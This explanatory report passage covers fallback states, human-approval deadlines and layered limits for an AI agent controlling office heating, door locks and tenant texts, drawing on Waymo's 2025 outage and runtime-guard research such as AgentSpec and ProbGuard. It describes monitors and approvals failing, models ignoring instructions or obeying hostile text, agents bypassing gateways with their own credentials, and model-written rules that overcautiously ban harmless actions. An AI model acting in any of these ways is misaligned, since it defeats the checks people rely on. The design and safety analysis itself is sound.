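For leaks, NIH describes a valve that closes automatically when a detector near the unit gets wet. Closing the valve on weak evidence makes sense because a false alarm reduces cooling, while a missed leak can flood the plant room. It would not make sense on a pipe that also supplies the sprinklers, because closing the valve by mistake could let a fire spread.

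Smoke control uses fans and dampers to keep smoke out of escape routes, for example by blowing air into a stairwell. Starting the stairwell fan unnecessarily makes some noise, but people could die if it starts late, so the threshold for starting it should be low. This low threshold applies only to a response that engineers have worked out in advance. If a model chose the fans itself, it might push smoke towards people, which would be as bad as failing to act.

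### Four meanings of "no action"

"Take no action" can mean sending no command, holding the last value, returning to the schedule or switching off. Suppose the agent set the office heating to 8 °C for a holiday week, then stopped working at noon on the last Sunday, when it was −10 °C outside. The normal schedule is 14 °C at night and 20 °C from early Monday morning, and without heating, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures halves every 24 hours.

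| Meaning of "no action" | What the heating does | The office at 8 a.m. on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Send no new command | Keeps to 8 °C, because nothing clears the old command | 8 °C |
| Hold the last value | Keeps to 8 °C if the controller holds the setpoint, but stops responding to the weather if it holds the valve position | 8 °C, or colder if the night gets colder |
| Return to the schedule | Heats to 14 °C overnight, then to 20 °C | About 20 °C |
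| Switch off | Gives no heat | About 0 °C |

Sending no command has the same effect here as holding the last value, because the agent's old command is still in its BACnet slot. If the agent had never sent a command, the schedule would have been in control. The ASHRAE handbook chapter *Design and Application of Controls* recommends keeping buildings at about 13 to 16 °C at night to prevent freezing. A building at 8 °C therefore has less margin than usual, and pipes in its outside walls get colder than the rooms.

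Switching off is the worst choice here, though it would do no harm on a mild night. Returning to the schedule works best, but only if the local controller has a copy and the schedule suits the situation. After a fire alarm, for example, returning to the schedule could restart a ventilation fan that should stay off.

A designer can also choose a position for a device to take when it fails. Micropelt makes radiator valves that generate electricity from the radiator's heat. When a valve's stored energy runs low during the heating season, it opens to 50%, or stays where it is if it is already wider, and then stops responding to radio commands. The room may overheat, but Micropelt accepts this to avoid frost damage. Germany's grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), set a similar rule for heat pumps. A grid operator can cut a heat pump's power to 4.2 kW when the local network is overloaded,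 but can't switch it off completely.

### Doors without power

Electric locks come in two types. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) defines a fail-safe lock as one that is unlocked when it has no power, and a fail-secure lock as one that is locked. Both terms refer to entry from outside. On an ordinary door, people inside can leave with either type of lock, according to the door hardware website iDigHardware (2023). NIH therefore recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where people may need to get in quickly during an emergency. A fail-secure lock on the office's front door keeps strangers out during a power cut without trapping anyone inside.

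Locks that hold a door shut with an electromagnet can trap people. New York City's building code, in *Delayed egress locking systems* and the rules that follow it, requires electromagnetic locks on exit doors to release when they lose power. Where a sensor unlocks the door for people approaching from inside, the fire alarm must unlock it too, and the door must stay unlocked until somebody resets the alarm. These doors also need a button that cuts the lock's power directly, "independent of other electronics", so an agent cannot overrule it.

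Fire safety can also require a door to stay latched. NIH notes that electric strikes, which hold the latch from the door frame, must be fail secure on fire-rated doors. Otherwise the door could swing open and let fire through. Stairwell doors must hold back smoke but still let people return to a floor if the stairs become unusable. Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* describes the usual solution, in which cutting the power frees the handle on the stair side but the door stays latched until somebody turns that handle.

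The fallback also depends on who is in the building. *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), from Northern Ireland's fire service (NIFRS), sets out three categories of release from a British standard. Ordinary offices with trained staff can use any of them, but shops, hotels and schools need the strictest, "critical". A critical door must release within two minutes if the fire alarm system loses power, and within six minutes if a radio link to the door fails, compared with 120 minutes for a lost link in the other two categories.

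For some care homes and mental health units, NIFRS accepts a less strict category after a risk assessment. Under the critical category, removing a smoke detector for maintenance could unlock the exits, and a resident with dementia might wander out alone. According to iDigHardware (2026), the US model codes also allow locked exits on wards like these, but the doors must unlock if the sprinklers or smoke detectors activate or the lock loses power.

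### Commands that lapse

Equipment can go to its fallback state only if it can detect that the agent has stopped. One way to detect this is with a heartbeat, a signal that the agent's software sends at regular intervals. A watchdog timer in the local controller counts down, and each heartbeat restarts it. If the timer reaches zero, the controller drops the agent's commands and takes over.

VOLTTRON's *Heartbeat Signal* describes a building control platform that writes 1 and 0 alternately to a chosen point on a device, every 60 seconds by default. A constant value would be less useful because it would look the same if the software had crashed. If the signal stops, the device should "ideally" return to normal operation, but it will do so only if somebody has programmed it to respond to the signal's absence. An installer should test this by unplugging the agent.

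A timer that is too short triggers needless takeovers. At one heartbeat a minute, a controller should receive 1,440 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random and the controller takes over after one miss, it will take over about 14 times a day. If it waits for three misses in a row, it will take over about once in two years, and the three-minute delay hardly matters for heating. Real networks tend to lose several messages together, so takeovers after three misses would be more frequent than this estimate.

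VOLTTRON's heartbeat shows only that the platform is running. The agent could be stuck while the platform keeps the agent's old commands in force, so each command also needs an end time, such as "21 °C until 15:00". The agent has to renew the command if the room still needs it.

A local controller can easily take over if the agent only changes setpoints. In the usual arrangement that ASHRAE describes, a local loop with its own sensor and controller runs the equipment, separately from supervisory functions. If the agent moves the valve directly, somebody has to build a local loop and keep it ready. The controller also needs preset values to fall back on. KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* describes an energy meter that displays the time since the last heartbeat and applies preset power limits when it has connection problems.

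A watchdog can't help with an agent that is working as designed and waiting for a person to answer a question.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of the traffic lights. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis in the city stopped while waiting for answers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) added that a car waits until somebody answers its request. Answers usually come quickly, and the system coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars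 remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the count overstates the effect of the unanswered questions. It also doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond two minutes.

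*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because ending new trips doesn't clear the road of cars that have already stopped. The agency warns that its records weren't designed to count such incidents and probably miss many of them.

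Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. The outage information seems sensible because it makes a dark signal much easier to interpret, so the car can proceed without accepting more risk. But Waymo doesn't tell the regulator how often a remote worker's answer had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the change removed.

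Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the breakdown "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the cars were designed to wait indefinitely.

A self-driving car that can't continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a fallback state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, one that excludes pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. That seems right, because stopping may keep the car itself safe while blocking an ambulance behind it.

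Waymo cars have since blocked streets in incidents that better information about power cuts could not have prevented. On July 4, 2026, dozens were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars caused jams at flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

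### Three hundred questions at once

Waymo (2026) says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Remote help works for a large fleet as long as the cars need it at different times, but a power cut makes many cars request help at once.

Suppose 300 requests arrive together and five reviewers each handle one request a minute. The last answer comes after an hour, and the average wait is about 30 minutes. If an answer is useful only within two minutes, 290 of the 300 come too late. Answering them all in time would take 150 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If six new requests arrive every minute, the five reviewers will never catch up.

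Sorting the requests by urgency helps more than adding a few staff. If 20 of the 300 are urgent and reviewers take those first, they finish them in four minutes. If reviewers work in order of arrival, an urgent request could wait the full hour. One answer, such as "the power is out across this district", can also settle many requests. Smith suggests that poor sorting can make delays spiral, because some stopped cars block others and may have to move first. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it was creating a triage system, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

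The office agent could cause the same pile-up on a smaller scale. If it asks the manager about forty zones on a cold night and the manager takes two minutes over each, the last answer comes after 80 minutes. If the manager is asleep, none of the zones gets an answer until morning.

### A deadline and an outcome for every question

Every question therefore needs a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody answers. The right outcome depends on the costs. Take the 5% frost risk from the start of this section and a courier at the door whom the agent is 90% sure about. Asking costs 0.3, as before, and only half of all questions get an answer in time. If waiting does no harm, the choices are worth:

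| | Frost, p = 0.05 | Front door, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act without asking | 4.00 | −9.00 |
| Ask, and treat silence as no | 2.18 | 0.15 |
| Ask, and treat silence as yes | 4.18 | −4.35 |

An agent can't use the same rule for every unanswered request. If it asks to unlock a door and nobody replies, it must leave the door locked. But if it asks to turn on the heating to prevent frost damage, it must go ahead even without a reply, because asking and then doing nothing protects the building less than acting without asking.

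The deadline for an answer has to leave enough time for the action to work. If the heating in the cold office is off, the temperature falls from 8 °C to 5 °C in about six hours. The agent can reasonably give the manager half an hour to answer, but not until morning. With a leak, even five minutes may be too long, so it is better to close the valve first and then ask whether to reopen it.

Regulators can set deadlines for people as well. New California rules require driverless-car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the companies must also clear their cars from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The 30-second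 limit would have helped the dispatchers who spent a long time on hold, but it doesn't cover questions the cars send.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A reviewer can answer quickly and still answer badly, especially after approving dozens of similar requests that day. Claude Code, a programming agent, asks its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

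Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these approvals.

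Research on other users supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and attributed 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

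If the manager approves requests carelessly, asking before unlocking the front door can be worse than keeping it locked. With p = 0.9, asking a perfectly reliable manager is worth 0.6. If the manager approves every genuine courier but catches only 13.6% of the strangers, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 99 − 0.3, or about −8. Asking is worthwhile only if the manager catches at least about 94% of the strangers.

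A manager who gets three door requests a day will probably review them better than a programmer reviews the fiftieth command of the afternoon. That is a good reason to let the agent make small heating changes without asking and save its questions for doors and mass messages. The request should also describe the effect, such as "Unlock the street door for 30 seconds for a courier who is not on today's list", so the manager has something to check.

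## Where should the limits be enforced?

A manager might approve a dangerous command without reading it, so something else has to be able to stop it. A designer can put limits in four places: the model's instructions, the gateway, the controller or messaging service that receives the command, and a hardware interlock. An interlock is a rule in hardware or a local controller that blocks a dangerous action no matter what command arrives. Different information is available in each place, so a limit that is easy to enforce in one may be impossible to enforce in another.

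### Following one bad command

Suppose the manager wants to save energy by letting the server room warm from 22 °C to 25 °C, but types "set the server room to 35 °C". ASHRAE recommends 18 to 27 °C for the air entering servers, so this command could damage equipment or make it shut down.

If the model's instructions include the allowed temperature range, a good model will probably ask whether the manager meant 25 °C. Later components can't ask this, because only the model can see the conversation. But a model can ignore its instructions, and the command then goes ahead without any alert. The text an agent reads can also contain hostile instructions, so limits must not depend on the model alone.

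The gateway compares 35 °C with the range for that room, rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent. It can't detect that the manager meant 25 °C, and it can't control commands that bypass it, such as those from a technician's laptop. If the gateway crashes, nothing the agent sends should get through. The room then stays at 22 °C, because the local controller keeps the last setpoint it accepted.

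The controller may have its own maximum, say 28 °C, which applies equally to the agent, the technician and the schedule. The receiving end is also the only place that can discard a duplicate created by the network, which is why the service's guarantees mattered most for some of the faults in LIMBO. But a controller has little or no information about who asked for a change and why, and its factory settings may well allow 35 °C. If the controller stops working, the equipment goes to its fallback state, which for a server room should probably be full cooling.

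If all three let the command through, the room warms up. A separate thermostat, wired directly to a backup cooling unit, could start that unit at 32 °C. It responds to the air temperature, not the command, so it also protects the servers if a compressor breaks. However, it acts only after the room has warmed, and a broken one may go unnoticed for years unless somebody tests it. No equivalent hardware can stop a text once the messaging service has accepted it.

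| Place | Errors it can stop | What it lacks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Misread or incomplete requests | A guarantee that the model follows them | The command goes ahead, usually with no warning |
| Gateway | Forbidden values, wrong recipients, too many actions | What the person meant, and commands that bypass it | The agent can't act, so wanted actions are missed |
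| Controller or service | Out-of-range values from any sender, duplicate copies | Who asked, and why | Equipment goes to its fallback state, and messages stop |
| Hardware interlock | Dangerous physical conditions, whatever the cause | Everything except its own sensor's reading | Nobody notices until the danger arises |

Enforcing a limit in several layers helps only if the layers don't share a fault. If an installer copies the same wrong maximum into the prompt, the gateway and the controller, none of the three will enforce the right limit. A backup thermostat that relies on the main controller's sensor can't detect overheating that the sensor misses.

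### What a gateway rule contains

A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. In its notation, a limit for the server room might look like this:

```
rule @server_room_limit
trigger set_temperature
check
  is_server_room
  above_27_degrees
enforce
  stop
end
```

When the agent is about to set a temperature, the software runs the two checks, each a short function that someone has written. The response applies only if both are true. AgentSpec has four responses: end the task, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Ending the task is drastic, since an agent halfway through sending a water notice would abandon that too. A building gateway needs a milder response that refuses one call and lets the agent continue.

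AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches. For a building, the opposite default is safer. Suppose the company puts servers in a former store cupboard, and nobody adds it to the list of server rooms. In AgentSpec, the rule above wouldn't apply, and the agent could set the cupboard to 35 °C. A gateway that refuses any action without a matching rule would block the command until somebody had classified the room.

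A few rules for the office agent could look like this:

| Command | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Set an office temperature | 18 to 23 °C | Allow |
| Set an office temperature | Above 23 °C | Change to 23 °C and tell the agent |
| Set the server room temperature | 18 to 27 °C | Escalate to the manager |
| Set the server room temperature | Below 18 °C or above 27 °C | Refuse |
| Anything else | None | Refuse |

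Changing a requested value is reasonable when a tenant asks for 24 °C and gets 23 °C. It would be a poor response to the server room command, because lowering 35 °C to 27 °C would turn an obvious mistake into a plausible setting that nobody wanted. A value that far outside the range suggests a misunderstanding, which a refusal is more likely to expose.

### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, a programming agent and a self-driving system. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. It carried out no hazardous tasks once the rules were added. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules seem to have blocked about 7% of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished.

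The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested. One rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. The result shows that a short list of rules can cover many known dangers, but it gives little evidence about dangers that nobody listed.

The rules flagged 333 programs that the programming agent was about to run in response to risky instructions. The researchers inspected these programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. A manager would probably still read alerts with that error rate. But every instruction in this test was meant to be risky, so ordinary requests would produce a larger share of false alarms.

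The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the household robot, about 96% of the actions these rules blocked were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. Some rules were too narrow, such as one for the programming agent that protected only the files named in its examples and missed similar ones. Others were too broad. One rule, written in response to a warning about spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A model asked to protect electrical equipment from heat might similarly forbid heating any room with a computer in it. Generated rules could save an engineer time, but someone needs to test them on wanted actions as well as dangerous ones.

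### Checking the proposal against the building

A range check can pass a command whose stated reason is false. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) requires the agent to submit a reason with each proposed action. Ordinary software first checks the action against written policy and the true state of the system, then compares the reason with current measurements. If the agent proposes shutting down a server and gives an overloaded processor as the reason, but the load is only 15%, the software blocks the action.

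In the office, this check would catch an agent that proposed 26 °C for the server room "because it is too cold" when the sensor read 22 °C. It wouldn't catch the manager's typing error, because the agent would truthfully report that the manager had asked for 35 °C. The allowed temperature range would still be needed to block that change.

The researchers He and Yu tested the design on 10,000 proposals for simulated cloud-computing operations. Of the 2,500 unsafe proposals, the policy check stopped 2,325 and the comparison with measurements stopped the other 175. All 7,500 legitimate proposals ran. But they had been built to comply with the rules, so the test can't measure how often the system would refuse a sensible request that its rules hadn't anticipated.

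The design depends on every change going through the checks, so the checking software holds all the credentials and creates a short-lived one for each approved action. An office gateway needs the same arrangement, because an agent with its own password for the building management system can bypass every rule.

If the software can't read a proposal or complete a check, it rejects the proposal. That works for the server room, where the existing setpoint is safe. But if heating a cold pipe required a gateway check, a failed check could let the pipe freeze. The local controller should therefore run frost protection without a gateway check.

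### Predicting trouble before it starts

AgentSpec's rules usually check the next action, but a series of individually harmless actions can also lead to danger. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on. Leaving for a minute is fine, but the risk grows the longer the robot stays away.

ProbGuard estimates that risk in four steps:

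1. An expert chooses the facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and how long it has been away. Each combination is a state.
2. The software watches the agent work and counts how often each state leads to each other state.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities and calculates the chance of staying safe from the current state.
4. If that chance is below a threshold, it stops the agent or warns it and lets it plan again.

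Suppose someone reduces the server room's cooling for maintenance. In each ten-minute period, there is a 70% chance that the cooling returns to normal, a 20% chance that it stays reduced and a 10% chance that the room overheats. The chance of recovering before overheating is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene at the start, while one with a threshold of 80% would not.

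The choice of threshold mattered enormously in tests with a simulated household robot:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the robot prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but also more than four-fifths of task completions. Warning the robot instead let it do far more useful work, but relied on the model to respond sensibly. A warning may be enough for an agent that controls heating, but the remaining 14% would be hard to accept for one that controls a door.

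In driving simulations, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms on safe journeys. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The stricter settings gave earlier warnings, up to 39 seconds ahead compared with 16, but a monitor that flags every safe journey is useless. At 0.3, the warning sometimes came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

ProbGuard used 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than its mathematical guarantee requires, and its probabilities don't change after deployment. In a building, a new tenant or a different cleaning schedule could make those probabilities wrong. Prediction seems better suited to slow problems, such as a room gradually overheating, with fixed limits as a backup for when the prediction fails.

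The checks themselves take very little time:

| System | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | 12.4 milliseconds in the median case |
| ProbGuard, household robot | Under 50 milliseconds with stored results, 430 without |
| ProbGuard, driving | About 100 milliseconds |

These delays are too short to notice when waiting for a radiator to heat up. Asking a person or a second model takes far longer, and a wrong refusal can delay the action indefinitely.

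### Designs made for buildings

*SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a gateway between a small local language model and a building's devices. The model receives a list of devices with their current states, permitted actions and allowed values. It returns a message for the user and a separate list of commands. Before sending a command on, ordinary software checks that the device exists, supports the action and accepts the value. Only the command list can reach the equipment, so text in the message can't operate a device.

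After additional training, the model produced valid output for 98% of requests with short device descriptions, with an average response time of 1.6 seconds, and for 96% of requests with long ones, with an average of 3.0 seconds. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised validity by less than two percentage points but increased response time by 58% to 118%.

A valid command can still be wrong. On a separate set of 2,000 test cases, the same model got the action and its values right, or correctly issued no command, only 85% of the time. The check can't close that gap, as the server room command shows. If the cooling unit accepts setpoints from 16 to 35 °C, 35 °C is valid. The device list describes what the unit can do, so somebody has to add a tighter limit for what the room needs. Wu and colleagues tested only simulated devices, so they didn't measure how long real equipment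 takes to respond.

Limits outside the model matter most when something has gone wrong. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested six language models on 25 failure scenarios, such as power cuts, lost cloud connections and disagreeing sensors. They scored each model's commands against a reference answer, with lower scores for missing or unnecessary commands. Scores ranged from 33% to 49%, whether or not the model worked step by step. On ordinary tasks with several devices, the better models scored 85% to 90%.

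There are too few scenarios to rank the models reliably, and a missing command isn't always dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that a building shouldn't rely on the model to choose its fallback state during a power cut.

In the same study, researchers connected an agent to Home Assistant, an open-source home automation program, with restricted tools and a temporary access token that the user could revoke. When they asked for information from a forbidden part of the system, the agent tried its permitted tools and failed to get it. The trial was informal and involved no critical devices, but it shows the advantage of withholding a power entirely, since the limit held even though the agent kept trying.

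Another design limits the options before the controller chooses. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an office with seven zones, each with a four-speed fan, giving 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Every five minutes, a language model lists the acceptable speeds for each fan. A second program, trained by trial and error, then picks the best remaining combination. On a typical day, this "action mask" left 18% of the combinations available.

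The mask reduced the learned controller's predicted discomfort from 12.0% of occupants to 7.3%, and its daily energy use from 157 to 141 kilowatt-hours. Choosing at random from the options the mask allowed used 22% less energy than choosing at random from all options, which suggests that the mask removed many bad choices.

But the mask is based on what operators did in the past, which isn't necessarily safe. To train the language model, Zhong and colleagues found the 50 most similar moments in the building's history and allowed any fan speed used in at least 5% of them. If operators had routinely overcooled a room, the mask would permit that too. If they had never faced an extreme heatwave, it might exclude the full fan speed the room needed. The records covered just 16 days in August 2021, so they included no winter data. A building could use such a mask to guide routine choices, but the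 gateway and local controller would still need fixed limits.

### Google's cooling system

Google combined several of these layers before language-model agents existed. In 2016, it built an AI system that recommended ways to save energy in its data centres, and operators decided whether to follow them. Two years later, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. It worked like this:

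1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
2. It estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
3. It checked the remaining actions against safety constraints set by the data centre's operators.
4. It sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again, against its own constraints.
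5. Operators could switch off AI control at any time. The local system then took over, using its ordinary rules.

With the double check, the local limits still apply if the cloud software has a fault or a message is corrupted. A command for 35 °C would have to pass both lists. The handover matters just as much, because operators would hesitate to switch off the AI if that also switched off the cooling.

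Google gave up some possible savings by deliberately keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used. Even so, MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that the improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. The announcement doesn't include the number of actions each check blocked, so the result shows that layered limits can coexist with large savings, but not which layers were worth having.

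The confidence filter is the hardest part to copy. Google's networks predicted measurable quantities, such as energy use, so engineers could check the predictions against the results. A language model's confidence in its interpretation of a tenant's request is much harder to check, and usually too high.

*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a different learned controller could safely regulate a Google server floor after a few hours of learning. In 2022, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two other facilities. These systems also optimised numbers and did not have to interpret people's requests.

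Official guidance supports enforcing the final safety limits outside the model. In December 2025, the US cyber-security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies call for human oversight and failsafes, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. In the office, this means the model may propose a server room temperature, but the controller should enforce the maximum and a separate circuit should run the emergency cooling. The agencies leave each operator to set the limits.

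### The case against a heavy gateway

A gateway with hundreds of rules has its own problems. Rules go stale when a building changes and nobody updates them. If the company turns the server room into a meeting room, the old rule will still send the manager a question every time somebody there asks for more heat. A gateway that refuses by default will also block everything in a newly opened wing until someone writes rules for that wing.

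Rules also don't account for context. A reasonable ban on unlocking the front door after 10 p.m. would keep out a plumber who arrives at 11 to fix a burst pipe. The model may have the manager's message about the plumber, but the gateway checks only the time. An exception for plumbers would solve this case but would still keep out an electrician.

If the office agent attempted 100 wanted actions a day and the gateway blocked 7% of them, roughly the loss in AgentSpec's household test, seven wanted actions would fail each day. If people complained, the manager might loosen the rules or give the agent a way around them. Either change could leave the building less safe than it would be under a shorter list of rules that people were willing to keep.

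These are good reasons to keep the gateway small, but not to remove it. It should enforce limits that ordinary software can check reliably, such as temperature ranges, recipient lists and rate limits. The model can interpret meaning and handle exceptions, with a person deciding the risky ones. The controller and interlocks protect against physical danger. The gateway should also log every refusal and the rule that caused it, so that if a rule has blocked fifty wanted actions and no bad ones, the manager can reconsider that rule without switching off the rest.

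## How are the limits chosen for a particular action, and what do they cost?

Every rule in a gateway needs numbers, such as a highest temperature or a longest wait, and the right numbers differ from one action to the next. Four questions settle most of them:

- Can anyone undo the action? If not, the agent needs stronger evidence before it acts.
- How soon must it happen? The answer limits how long the agent can wait for a person, and sets the time after which the command should expire.
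- What does a repeat do? If a second copy changes anything, the command needs an idempotency key.
- How many people does it reach? Their losses all count towards the cost of a mistake.

Designers should also ask whether the effects of inaction can be undone. Turning up the heating is easy to reverse, but leaving it low can let a pipe freeze and burst, which is irreversible. Heating a room because a tenant feels cold and heating it because a pipe may freeze are therefore separate actions with separate limits, even though the agent makes the same tool call for both.

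### Three actions, three sets of limits

This table covers an ordinary case of each action: a tenant wants a warmer room, a courier wants to come in, and the manager wants to tell tenants about a water shut-off. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Office heating | Front door | Tenant notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, apart from the energy used | Only until somebody walks in | No |
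| How soon must it happen? | Within half an hour | Within a few minutes | Before the water goes off |
| What does a repeat do? | Nothing, if the command is absolute | May keep the door unlocked for longer | Sends a second text |
| How many people does it reach? | Everyone in the zone | Everyone in the building | Up to 200 |
| Threshold for acting | 0.7, or 0.25 for one degree for an hour | 0.997 | 0.97 |
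| Form of command | "21 °C until 15:00" | "Unlock for 30 seconds", with a key, void after 60 seconds | A list of recipients with a key for each, void once the water is off |
| Ordering rule | Version check, and a person's setting wins | One queue, which the fire alarm bypasses | A newer version replaces an unsent one |
| Rate limit | 3 changes, then one every 10 minutes, up to 2 °C above the schedule | 2 unlocks, then one every 10 minutes | 3 texts per tenant, then one an hour |
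| Fallback state | The schedule, with local frost protection | Locked from outside, free to leave | Unsent, and the manager knows |
| Deadline for a human answer | 10 minutes, then one degree for an hour | 2 minutes, then stay locked | Half an hour before the shut-off, then ask a deputy |

The heating thresholds come from the earlier formulas, assuming that a wrong change does as much harm as a right one does good. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the agent asks first. Heating a room by one degree unnecessarily does little harm, so the agent can make a small change if nobody answers. A version check suits heating because when it rejects a change, the agent usually only has to redo a subtraction. The 2 °C cap prevents a slow climb that the rate limit would allow.

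The door's threshold is again based on the harm of letting in a stranger being 99 times the benefit of letting in a courier. A model's stated confidence isn't reliable enough for that threshold, so the gateway should accept only a match on the delivery list or a person's approval. Relying on the list is still a judgement, since a thief can read a name off a parcel. The queue keeps each unlock and its relock in order, and the allowance of two lets in couriers who arrive together.

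The notice threshold is based on the assumption that a wrong text does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The manager usually wrote the request, so any doubt is likely to be about the recipients or the time. The limit of three texts allows for the original, an update and a correction. If neither the manager nor the deputy answers, the notice is not sent. That is tolerable for a notice about water but not for a gas leak, which needs a warning that somebody approved in advance.

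### A visitor at 11 p.m.

Somebody at the street door types "dan re leak 3rd fl cn u let" into the intercom. Nobody has booked a plumber, and the building's network is losing messages. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that the manager would want the door open.

That is far below the threshold, so the agent asks the on-call manager: "A visitor at the street door says they are Dan, about a leak on floor 3. No plumber is booked. Unlock for 30 seconds?" The manager says yes after 70 seconds. The gateway sends the unlock command, but the network loses it. After ten seconds without a reply, the gateway resends it with the same key, and the door opens.

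| Safeguard | Seconds added | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a booking | 1 | Mistaken: a stranger gets in |
| Check the gateway's rules | 0.01 | Mistaken: a forbidden unlock |
| Record the command before sending it | 0.1, occasionally more than 1 | Repeated or missed: a crash wipes out what the gateway was doing |
| Ask the manager | 70 here, 120 at most | Mistaken: a stranger gets in |
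| Queue for the door | 0 here, about 10 behind another command | Mistaken: lock and unlock commands run in the wrong order |
| Wait, then resend with the same key | 10 | Missed: the first command got lost. The key prevents a repeat |
| Expiry after 60 seconds | 0 | Mistaken: the door opens after the visitor has left |

Some of these times were measured on other systems. The lock's response times come from Sengupta and colleagues. The recording time comes from *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), which compared versions of a tool-calling system with different safeguards. On a Windows computer, the full set of safeguards added about 0.09 seconds to the median action and 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. It also cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh, leaving three per second, which is still far more than an office needs.

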